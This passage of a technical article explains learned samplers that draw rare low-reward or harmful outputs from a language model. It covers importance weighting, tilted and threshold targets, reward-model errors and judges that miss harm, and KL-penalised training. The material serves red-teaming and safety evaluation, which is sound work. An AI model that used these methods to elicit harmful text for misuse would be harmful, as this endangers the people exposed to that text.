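# Learned samplers for finding low-reward outputs of a language model

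## Why rare bad outputs call for a second sampler

A learned sampler for low-reward outputs is a language model trained to write the bad text that another language model could plausibly produce but rarely does. Researchers use its output to measure failures that ordinary testing would miss, and to train the tested model against those failures. Statisticians call this kind of stand-in sampler a proposal distribution, or proposal.

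The idea depends on treating a language model as a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The same prompt can produce a refusal on one draw and harmful instructions on another. Here p stands for the model under test.

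Deciding which outputs are bad requires a reward model, a separate network, usually trained on human preferences, that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number r(x, y). An output counts as bad if its reward falls below a chosen threshold η. Developers also use this score in reinforcement learning, where they adjust the language model so that its outputs earn more reward on average. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures before users do, also needs a reward model or a similar scorer when the attacks are automated.

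### What a million draws can miss

Suppose that the model fails on some prompt with probability ε = 10⁻⁶. The chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε). A tester who draws a million outputs therefore has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and needs about three million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Estimating the failure rate takes far more samples than finding a single failure. If the tester counts failures among n samples, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nε), where ε is the true failure rate. An error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred observed failures, or a hundred million samples if the rate is one in a million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) suggest on the order of a million samples for a failure rate of one in 100,000,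 which would yield about ten failures and an error of around 30%. When the rate is well below 1/n, the count is nearly always zero, so the tester cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A test of a thousand queries has about a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a million queries. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure relayed by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each user received one reply a week, which is surely too few, and one reply in a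 million were bad, which is an assumed rate, ChatGPT would send about 1,200 bad replies a week. Liu and colleagues start from a count of 2.5 billion messages a day, at which the same rate gives about 2,500 bad replies a day.

These are expected counts, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day at a failure rate of one in a million. A footnote equates the chance of at least one failure with the expected number, 1. The chance is about 63%, because the two are approximately equal only when the expected number is small. Their wider point still holds, since over a week the chance is above 99.9%.

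The same paper has evidence that such low but non-zero rates are common. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training). For each query, they first took a single "greedy" output, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random outputs. The share of queries with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The ranking of the models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B only until the number of draws per query passed about a thousand.

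Those percentages depend heavily on the automated judge that decided which outputs were harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would mark a perfectly safe query as unsafe about 63% of the time over 10,000 draws. The exact percentages should therefore be read with some caution, though the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain why the models differ so much. The exercise also took a lot of sampling, with more than 15 million outputs for 313 queries.

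### Reinforcement learning runs short of bad examples

One might hope that training on the reward would remove the failures without anyone having to look for them. Here the same scarcity gets in the way. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, the developer draws outputs from the current model and moves its parameters in the direction

average over draws y from p(· | x) of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

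The last factor, ∇ log p(y | x), is the change in parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. The baseline b is typically the average reward for the prompt. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. Outputs that the model never draws contribute no term.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers a bad output's probability only when the model happens to produce that output. Training can also lower it indirectly, because raising the probability of some outputs must lower that of others, and because a penalty on one output may generalise to similar ones. Neither indirect effect targets the particular failure, and the direct effect occurs less often as training succeeds. If the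 rate of bad outputs falls from one in a million to one in ten million, the number expected in ten million samples falls from about ten to about one.

Drawing more samples would only partly help, because the objective is average reward. An output with probability one in a million and a reward ten points below the average lowers that average by 0.00001. Developers can transform the reward so that low scores count for more, but Zhao and colleagues note that such changes usually reduce average-case performance, and a harsher penalty has no effect on an output that the model never draws. Their training method, RePULSe, gets bad outputs from a separate learned proposal.

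### Proposals and importance weights

A developer could collect bad outputs by sampling from p and discarding everything else, but if one output in a million is bad, this takes about a million draws for each one kept. The developer can instead sample from another distribution, q, that produces bad outputs often, and then correct for the difference between q and p. Language models suit this purpose well because they can generate an output and compute its exact probability, as long as the developer has access to the token probabilities of both models.

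The correction starts from a target distribution σ(y | x), the distribution from which one would ideally draw. Usually only its unnormalised version σ̃ is computable: a non-negative number for each output, in the right proportions but not summing to one. The missing divisor is the normalising constant Z, the sum of σ̃ over all possible outputs, so that σ = σ̃/Z. For a draw y from the proposal, the importance weight is

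w(y) = σ̃(y | x) / q(y | x)

A draw that q produces more often than the target warrants gets a small weight, and one that q produces too seldom gets a large one. The average weight over many draws from q tends to Z. When Z is unknown and one wants the average of some quantity f under the target, self-normalised importance sampling divides each weight by the sum of all K weights:

average of f under σ ≈ Σᵢ Wᵢ f(yᵢ), where Wᵢ = w(yᵢ) / Σⱼ w(yⱼ)

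Picking one of the K draws at random, with probabilities Wᵢ, also gives an approximate sample from the target itself.

In one example, a model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, and produces the bad one with probability one in a million. The target multiplies the bad output's probability by a million and leaves the good output's unchanged, which makes the two about equally likely. The proposal produces the bad output a fifth of the time.

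| Output | Model p | Unnormalised target σ̃ | Proposal q | Weight σ̃/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Good | 0.999999 | about 1 | 0.8 | about 1.25 |

Ten typical draws from q contain two bad outputs and eight good ones. The weights of the bad outputs sum to 2 × 5 = 10, and those of the good outputs sum to 8 × 1.25 = 10. After normalising, each group has half the weight, as the target requires. The average weight is 20/10 = 2, which is Z. If the proposal had matched the target exactly, every weight would have been 2. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) state the general rule that with a perfect proposal all the weights equal Z, so their variance is zero.

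Self-normalised estimates are biased when the number of draws, K, is small. With one draw, the normalised weight is always 1, so the procedure returns the bad output 20% of the time, just as it would without the correction. The bias shrinks as K grows.

The same draws can give the failure rate. If the target is changed so that a bad output keeps its probability under p and a good one gets zero, Z is the failure rate. Each bad draw then has weight 0.000001/0.2 = 0.000005, and each good draw has weight 0. The average over the ten draws is 0.000001, which matches the true failure rate. With 1,000 draws from q, the relative error would be about 6%. Counting failures in draws from p would take about 250 million outputs to reach the same relative error.

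In this example every bad draw has the same weight, but a language model has an enormous number of different bad outputs, and a few to which q gives far too little probability can dominate the average. Worse, q may never produce some of them. Angell and colleagues require q to give positive probability to every output the model can produce, though covering every bad output is enough for estimating a failure rate. If the failures come in two equally common kinds and q only ever produces one of them, the estimate settles at half the true rate, and more draws from q will not reveal the error.

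One common measure of how far a proposal is from its target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(σ‖q) = Σ_y σ(y | x) · log[σ(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions can change its value. In the two-output example, KL(σ‖q) is about 0.22 and KL(q‖σ) is about 0.19 (with natural logarithms). If the proposal never produces the bad output, KL(σ‖q) becomes infinite, while KL(q‖σ) rises only to about 0.69. So when a proposal is fitted by minimizing KL(q‖σ), the penalty for ignoring the failures it is supposed to find is limited.

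The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues addresses the sampling problem without a second model, generating every token from the original one. At intervals, it uses the model's internal activations to group partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies outputs in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but poorly chosen groups make it noisy. The method doesn't require training a proposal, and the same outputs remain usable if the definition of failure changes later. However, it must start afresh for each prompt, while a trained proposal can serve many prompts and keep supplying bad outputs during training.

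### Sampling outputs and sampling prompts

So far, we have held the prompt fixed and asked how often the model fails on it and what those failures look like. The randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens, and the proposal is a distribution over outputs.

Other work samples prompts to find which ones make the model fail, or to estimate how often prompts from some population do so. Wu and Hilton study the second problem. They make the model deterministic by always taking its most probable next token, so each prompt either triggers the behaviour or does not. Only the prompt is random, so their importance weights are ratios of prompt probabilities. The failure rates in their tests lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the sampler has to find a triggering prompt before it can estimate the rate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report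 that for the rarest targets this search often finds none, and the estimate is then zero. Red teamers who want the prompts rather than a rate often use an attacker model, which is a language model trained to write prompts that make the model under test fail.

The two kinds of sampling meet in what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that one output drawn for that query shows the behaviour in question. If n queries have elicitation probabilities e₁ to eₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

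1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Output sampling estimates e for a single query, while prompt sampling looks for queries where e is large. Which is more useful depends on how the risk is spread. For example, a thousand prompts could have an average failure rate of one in a million. If every prompt has that rate, searching over prompts won't help, and only an output sampler will find the failures. If instead one prompt fails once in a thousand draws and the rest practically never do, a few thousand ordinary draws on that prompt would be enough, and using a proposal for outputs on the other 999 would be wasted effort. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk at deployment frequently comes from the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, which favours looking for those queries first. They also note that small probabilities can add up across a large deployment even when no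 single query is especially dangerous.

A developer can both search for attack prompts and use a learned proposal to sample outputs. The 2025 method of Zhao and colleagues takes its prompts as given, and they may be ordinary requests, attack prompts, or a mixture. Even a successful attack prompt may produce bad outputs on only some draws, and a learned proposal can then produce more of them, with more variety, than repeated sampling from the model would.

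## Defining which bad outputs to sample

A proposal needs a target to match, and the target has to give a weight to every output the model could write, including outputs that nobody has seen yet. For RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues considered two ways of doing this. One multiplies the model's own probability by a factor that grows as the reward falls:

σ(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(−β r(x, y)) / Z

The positive number β, the tilt strength, sets how strongly the target favours low reward. The other target keeps only the outputs that score below the threshold η:

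σ(y | x) = p(y | x) · 1[r(x, y) < η] / Z

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The normalising constant Z depends on the target and the prompt. For the threshold target, Z is the model's failure rate.

Both formulas keep the factor p. Without it, the first target would weight strings by their score alone. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different outputs of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so a sampler for that target would mostly produce strings that the model under test would almost never write. With p, the target weights equally low-scoring outputs in proportion to their probability, so the sampler draws failures that users might see.

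The two targets belong to a larger family, which Zhao and colleagues (2024) define by multiplying a base model's probability by any non-negative function of the finished output. That function could come from a preference model or a detector of bad behaviour, so a developer without a reward model could use a harm classifier's score.

### Four outputs under each target

Suppose a model can give four replies to a prompt. A is good, B is mediocre, C is bad, and D is worse. The table shows each reply's share of the target for several values of β and for a threshold of −3.

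| Output | Reward r | Model p | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | η = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 90% | 40.8% | 1.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 9% | 30.2% | 9.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0 |
| C | −4 | 0.9% | 22.3% | 49.1% | 14.1% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| D | −6 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 40.3% | 85.8% | over 99.9% | 10% |

With β at zero the target would simply be the model. As β grows, the target approaches pure reward minimisation, with all the probability on the lowest-scoring output that the model can produce at all. The balance between any two outputs follows from dividing one weight by the other:

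σ(D) / σ(C) = [p(D) / p(C)] · exp(β [r(C) − r(D)]) = (1/9) · exp(2β)

D overtakes C at β ≈ 1.1. This never happens under the threshold target, where C and D count as equally bad and keep the nine-to-one ratio they have under the model, however much worse D is.

### Choosing β and η

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the distribution, because normalizing by Z cancels the constant. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with β between 5 and 30, and used smaller values with a reward model whose scores had a wider range.

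At β = 5, an output that scores one point lower than an equally probable one gets 148 times the weight, and at β = 30 the factor is about ten trillion. The model's probabilities then matter only between outputs with nearly the same reward, which works against the purpose of including p. In practice the effect is probably milder than the formula implies. The proposal can start as a copy of the model, so its early draws are things the model would write, and the larger experiments used only four or five draws per prompt to approximate the target. When β is large, most of the weight will usually go to the lowest-scoring of these draws. The proposal therefore learns from the worst of a few fairly plausible outputs, which is far from the lowest-scoring output that exists.

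There is also a reason why β cannot be small. If bad outputs have total probability ε and score g points below good ones, they make up more than half of the tilted target only when

β > ln(1/ε) / g

For a failure rate of one in a million, β has to exceed about 1.4 if the gap is ten points and about 6.9 if it is two points. If the tilt is too weak for the failure rate, the sampler mostly produces acceptable outputs. The threshold target doesn't have this problem because it puts all its probability on outputs below η, no matter how rare they are.

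That seems to favour the threshold target, but learning to match it is difficult. Suppose the proposal starts as a copy of the four-output model and draws five outputs. The chance that neither C nor D is among them is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Every importance weight under the threshold target is then zero, and the draws carry no information about where the bad outputs are. Under the tilted target, every draw has some weight. If the five draws are four As and one B, then at β = 1 the B gets about 93% of the total weight, and the proposal moves towards B.

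B is mediocre rather than bad, so tilting the sampler toward it helps only if making mediocre replies more probable also makes bad ones more probable. One might expect this when the two kinds of reply share words or tone. If the worst failures look nothing like mediocre replies, the tilt may be in the wrong direction.

Zhao and colleagues report that the threshold target performed worse in limited testing. They suspect this is because it provides no signal when no draw passes the threshold, and does not push towards the lowest rewards among the draws that do pass. This is weak evidence against thresholds in general, because they give no figures for the comparison and their proposal had to find bad outputs from a few draws at a time. A developer who already had a stock of bad outputs might see a different result.

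Developers could reduce the problem by setting η at a percentile of the rewards that the proposal currently draws, so that some draws always pass, and lowering η as the proposal improves. They could also start with a looser threshold than the one that defines failure. Zhao and colleagues saw a hint of this in a simpler baseline with no learned proposal, which subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of any output below a threshold. A threshold of −3 reduced the share of outputs scoring below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did. (The paper omits the minus signs, but they are fairly clear from context.) Zhao and colleagues also tried raising or lowering β during training, but neither improved results.

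### Letting the target follow the model

When the goal is only to measure a finished model, p stays fixed and so does the target. RePULSe changes the model while training the proposal, so Zhao and colleagues define the target using the current version of p.

For example, suppose that, among the four outputs, training cuts C's probability from 0.9% to 0.01%, A's rises by the same amount, and D's stays the same. At β = 1, a target built on the current model lowers C's share from 49% to about 1% and raises D's from 40% to 78%, so most of the next draws are D, the failure that remains. A target built on the original model would still give C 49% of the draws, although the current model almost never produces it. Similarly, if training made some bad output more probable than it was originally, only a target built on the current model would give that output more weight.

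The only evidence for this choice is a footnote in which Zhao and colleagues report that targets based on the original model did worse in limited testing. The argument for the choice seems strong enough to make this result unsurprising.

A moving target also has a drawback, because the proposal has to keep finding the remaining bad outputs. And a fixed tilt puts less of the target on bad outputs as the model improves. If training reduced the probabilities of C and D to one in a million each, the two together would make up about 0.4% of the target at β = 1, and the sampler would draw mostly harmless text. At β = 5 they would still make up nearly all of the target. This may be part of why large values of β worked best. Zhao and colleagues observe that their proposal generally produces fewer undesirable outputs as the model learns to avoid them.

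### What a low score means

A reward model trained on human preferences gives low scores to anything people would rank below the alternatives, including nonsense and replies that ignore the question as well as harmful text. Zhao and colleagues therefore read outputs at different scores before choosing their threshold, η. They set η at −5 for their first reward model, whose scores ranged from about −7 to 7, and at −7 for their second, whose scores ranged from about −10 to 10. Most outputs below these thresholds were egregiously bad, while nonsense typically scored low but above them. They accepted that such strict thresholds would miss some undesirable outputs.

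Those thresholds defined failure during evaluation, but the proposals learned the tilted target, which has no cut-off. On prompts that asked for something harmful, the trained proposals wrote harmful replies. On ordinary prompts, they leaned towards nonsense. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the larger one started listing metals, from cadmium to zinc. The sampling worked correctly in these cases. When a prompt gives the model no natural way to be harmful, its lowest-scoring plausible replies are incoherent, and the target favours them. A developer who cares only about harm needs a score that measures harm, or has to choose prompts on which harm and low reward coincide.

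How far low-reward outputs coincide with harmful ones depends on the reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A two-billion-parameter model gave its lowest scores mainly to words for violence, slurs and profanity, while a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both also scored ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, which Christian and colleagues attribute to how often those words appear in rejected or unsafe training examples.

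One-word answers to an odd question are far from normal use, and the factor p would keep most stray code fragments out of a sampler's output. But p gives much less protection when the reward model wrongly gives a low score to fluent, harmless text about a minority group, because such text can be quite probable under the language model. A sampler will then collect the text as a failure, and training against the sampler's output would teach the language model to avoid the subject.

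The same experiment suggests that reward models distinguish less finely at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Most tokens received low scores bunched together, with a few high scores spread out above them, and in eight of the ten models the score was more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues think the greater sensitivity to positive words may be partly due to human raters usually being asked to pick the better of two responses. If they are right, the training data provides the least information for distinguishing a poor reply from a dangerous one.

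### How errors in the score affect the sampler

The score can have two kinds of error, with different effects on the target. One is a false alarm, which is a harmless output with a low score. Because the target multiplies by p, a false alarm matters more on a common output than on a rare one. If the reward model gave B a score of −4 by mistake, B would take up 84% of the target at β = 1. With a threshold target, even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when real failures are rare. If one output in a million is a real failure and the reward model puts one harmless output in 10,000 below η, the target is 99% harmless. Testing the reward model on a few thousand harmless responses would probably not reveal so low a rate.

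Missed harm is the opposite error, and it can't be detected from the sampler's output. If the reward model scored C at 4, C's share of the tilted target would fall from 49% to 0.03%. With the threshold target, C's share would fall to zero, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the true 1%. A better proposal would not help, because even a perfect proposal would match the target, including its mistakes.

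*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests Jev, a safety judge, as a source of reward for reinforcement learning by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Jev's confident errors were all harmful responses that it rated safe. It made this error on 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%). Llama-Guard-3, a widely used classifier, missed 15 of the same 30, though only about three shared misses would be expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. A sampler that targets outputs such a judge flags would therefore collect few false alarms, but it would hardly ever produce the kinds of harmful output the judge misses. Checking with a second classifier would catch only some of the harm the judge misses.

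Judges also do worse on text unlike their training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether attacks had succeeded, and found that many performed close to random guessing, depending on the model under attack. Adversarial prompts can produce distorted outputs that differ from the harmful responses the judges were trained on. The average score of several judges did not clearly correlate with human assessments. The outputs in that paper came from attacks on prompts, but a proposal trained to seek low reward also writes unusual text, and some of its more garbled outputs seem likely to confuse a judge.

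Capable judges disagree as well. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests AI agents that act for users across several online services, had two models judge the same scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, Opus 5 counted 46.0% of scenarios as harmful and GPT-5.6 counted 23.6%. Both found harm in only 19.6% of scenarios, while at least one found harm in 50.0%. Opus 5 found more harm than GPT-5.6 for three of the four agents tested. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from the same company as Opus 5. This could be chance, but it is a reason not to let a developer's own model define what counts as a failure in that developer's models.

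Some of this noise comes from the human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings of prompts with the same meaning could differ by 100 points depending on the wording. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn some of this sensitivity to wording.

### Whether extreme scores can be trusted

Whether an output with a very low reward is actually bad depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose the reward is r = v + e, where v is the output's true quality and e is the reward model's error. If v and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1, then an output that scores five points below average is, on average, four points below average in true quality. True quality falls by an average of four-fifths of a point for each point of reward, however low the score, so in this case lower scores do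 mean worse outputs on average.

Large errors can be much more common than they would be under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies optimisation towards high reward, but its mathematics also applies to low reward if every sign is reversed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, then as the threshold for selecting outputs becomes more extreme, selection eventually depends on error alone, and the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of ordinary outputs. Lowering η would then make the sampler's outputs less bad. Heavy tails also cause a problem for the tilted target. If the heavy tail is on the low side, the average of exp(−βr) is infinite for any positive β, so Z does not exist. A real language model has finitely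 many possible outputs, so Z is finite, but a few enormous errors could still dominate it.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. In one test, they scored 16,000 short outputs from a Llama chat model with a reward model called Starling 7B, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This gives only limited reassurance about low scores, because they were studying high scores and the longer tail in that test was on the low side. They also note that error and true quality are probably not independent in practice.

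That dependence can do harm even without heavy-tailed errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) analyses drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. It shows that if the errors are normally distributed with a width that depends on the output's true quality, then as N grows, the highest scores eventually come from the outputs with the widest errors, whatever their quality. The same algebra applies to the lowest scores. If a reward model's errors varied most on good outputs, for example because it sometimes badly mis-scores an unusual but excellent answer, its lowest scores would go mostly to good outputs.

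Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in real collections of outputs and occurred only in code generation. They again looked at the highest scores. Their work also shows why standard benchmarks of reward models reveal little about either end of the scale. A flaw confined to the most extreme one in 10,000 scores has almost no effect on average accuracy, and it hardly affects which output is selected until someone draws around 10,000 outputs. A learned proposal can reach that region with far fewer draws because it is trained to sample from it.

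The evidence therefore doesn't show that reward models break down at the bottom of their scale, but few people seem to have looked. The most direct check is to read what the sampler produces, as Zhao and colleagues did to set η. Reading low-scoring outputs reveals false alarms, but harmful outputs that the reward model missed have high scores, so a developer has to read high-scoring replies too, preferably replies to prompts where harm is likely.

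## Reward maximisation compared with matching a distribution

The tilted target fixes how often a sampler should produce each output, but a developer still has to train a model that does so. The most obvious method is reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed. The sampler q then earns more the worse its outputs score, and training maximises

average over draws y from q(· | x) of −r(x, y)

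The four replies from the previous section have rewards of 4 for A, 0 for B, −4 for C and −6 for D. A sampler scored on the negative of the reward averages 6 if it always writes D. Giving any probability to another reply lowers that average, so the best possible sampler writes only D. It never writes C, although C is nearly as bad and the model under test produces it nine times as often as D.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same collapse in ordinary training towards high reward. The optimum puts all its probability on the best-scoring text, or on several texts if their scores tie. Better exploration doesn't prevent this, because a learner that had seen every possible text would still settle on the top one. A more accurate reward doesn't prevent it either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement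 Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the objective.

In practice the sampler usually starts as a copy of the model under test, so p has some influence through the starting point. The natural policy gradient, an idealised form of training, shows how this influence fades. The log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in the sampler's rewards for them, where its reward is −r. After training time t, the sampler is therefore p(y | x) · exp(−t r(x, y)), normalised over outputs, which is the tilted target with β = t. A developer who stopped at the right time would get the target without explicitly training for it, but continuing would eventually leave only D. Real training follows this path loosely at best, but the idealised case may explain why a reward-maximising sampler can look varied early in training and repetitive later.

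### A penalty that makes the tilted target optimal

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from p:

J(q) = average over q of [−r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p)

At β = 1, a sampler that always writes D gets a reward of 6 and a penalty of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.91, for a total of −0.91. One that always writes C gets a reward of 4 and a penalty of about 4.71, for a total of −0.71. With the penalty included, C therefore scores higher than D, and some mixture of replies might score higher than both.

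The best mixture turns out to be the tilted target. The KL divergence is itself an average over draws from q, so the two terms combine into one sum:

J(q) = Σ_y q(y) · [−r(y) − (1/β) · log(q(y) / p(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(q) = −(1/β) · Σ_y q(y) · log[q(y) / (p(y) · exp(−β r(y)))]

The denominator is the unnormalised target, which equals Z · σ(y). Therefore

J(q) = (1/β) · [log Z − KL(q‖σ)]

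Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals σ, so the tilted target σ is the only optimum. In the example, its score is about 0.001, the maximum for any sampler.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley prove this for high reward. (Their β multiplies the penalty, so it is one divided by the β used here.) They interpret p as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as evidence, which makes the target a Bayesian posterior. The result is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in control theory. It also notes that the result matches the mathematics of variational inference, where statisticians approximate a difficult distribution with the closest member of an easier family.

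Developers already use this objective, with the sign of the reward reversed, to make chatbots more helpful. Zhao and colleagues argue that learned proposals generally add no new dangerous capability, since anyone with reinforcement learning code could reverse the reward and get something similar.

The equivalence is hard to apply to the threshold target. To express that target as a reward, good outputs would need a reward of minus infinity. A language model gives every string some probability, however small, so every sampler would score minus infinity and the score could not guide training towards a better sampler.

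### How far the penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives non-zero probability to every output that the reference model can produce, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but some of those probabilities can be tiny. At β = 5, the target in the example gives A a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and D more than 99.9%, so the output of a sampler that matched it perfectly would still look collapsed.

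*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the penalty helps to determine the shape of the target as well as how training approaches it. The paper finds concentrated targets under two common conditions, a weak penalty and equal rewards, and both matter for sampling bad outputs. The values of β that worked best for Zhao and colleagues, 5 to 30, correspond to penalty weights between 0.2 and about 0.03, which are weak unless the rewards lie close together. If two failures both score −5 and the model under test produces one of them a thousand times as often as the other, the target keeps that ratio at every β. This is right for measuring how often the model fails, but a developer who wants to see many kinds of failure may need a different target.

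Reversing the penalty to get more variety, by replacing KL(q‖p) with KL(p‖q), changes the target. In the four-reply example with a penalty weight of 1, the new optimum gives D about 89%, A 9%, B 1.5% and C less than 0.5%. The reversed penalty forces the sampler to keep some probability on whatever the model often writes, which is mostly good replies, but the reward still puts nearly all the rest on D. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, under the reversed penalty, the total probability of all options except the one with the highest reward is at most the penalty weight divided by the gap between the highest reward and the next highest.

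### Two ways to fit an imperfect sampler

A real proposal never matches its target exactly, because training is finite and the network may be unable to represent the target. Training therefore trades one kind of mismatch against another. Penalised reward maximisation minimises KL(q‖σ), as the derivation showed, which gives a mode-seeking fit. A mode is a region of high probability, such as one kind of bad output. Minimising KL(σ‖q) instead gives a mass-covering fit.

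Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, note that these and many other measures of mismatch have the same optimum if the sampler can represent the target. If it can't, their optima can differ. Even when the optimum is the same, one measure may be easier to train on than another.

The table compares three samplers with the target at β = 1. The collapsed sampler writes C 97% of the time, the uniform sampler writes all four replies equally often, and the third sampler is the model under test.

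| Sampler | A | B | C | D | KL(q‖σ) | KL(σ‖q) | Value of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.6% | 9.0% | 49.1% | 40.3% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Collapsed | 1% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 0.60 | 1.36 | about 58 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.39 | about 610 |
| Model under test | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 3.56 | 4.31 | about 5 |

The mode-seeking measure prefers the collapsed sampler, and the mass-covering measure prefers the uniform one. KL(q‖σ) averages over what the sampler writes, so it penalises the uniform sampler for writing A a quarter of the time when the target hardly ever does. It barely registers that the collapsed sampler neglects D, because the collapsed sampler so rarely writes D. KL(σ‖q) averages over what the target contains. D makes up 40% of the target and 1% of the collapsed sampler's output, and this alone adds about 1.49 to the divergence. (The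 total is lower because C's contribution is negative.)

The last column gives the approximate number of draws from the target that would be as informative as 1,000 weighted draws from the sampler. The standard approximation divides the number of draws by the average squared importance weight, after scaling the weights to average 1. The uniform sampler is about ten times as useful as the collapsed one by this measure, although half of its draws are A or B. When the collapsed sampler writes D, that draw has a weight of about 40, so a few such draws dominate any average.

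*TMPO* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses Pinsker's inequality to give a guarantee for the mass-covering fit. No output's probability under q can differ from its probability under the target σ by more than √(KL(σ‖q)/2). *TMPO* says reward maximisation cannot give such a guarantee, but Pinsker's inequality also bounds the difference by √(KL(q‖σ)/2). The guarantee is also of little use for rare failures, because a sampler can completely miss a kind of failure that makes up 1% of the target and still be within one percentage point of the target's probabilities.

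For such rare kinds of failure, the two measures differ, but by less than the usual description of an infinite penalty implies. KL(σ‖q) stays finite because a language model never gives a string exactly zero probability. Suppose that a sampler matches the target except on one kind of failure, which has 1% of the target's probability. If the sampler produces that kind of failure one time in a million, KL(σ‖q) is about 0.08 and KL(q‖σ) is about 0.01. Other errors in a partly trained sampler could easily outweigh this difference.

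### The distributional policy gradient

Minimising KL(σ‖q) looks harder than maximising reward, because the average is over the target, from which nobody can draw directly. The divergence splits into two sums:

KL(σ‖q) = Σ_y σ(y) · log σ(y) − Σ_y σ(y) · log q(y)

Only the second sum depends on q. Making the divergence smaller therefore means raising the log-probability that q gives to text from the target, which is how developers train language models on ordinary text, with σ in place of the training corpus. The parameters should move in the direction

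average over draws y from σ of ∇ log q(y)

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, replace the draws from σ with weighted draws from the sampler:

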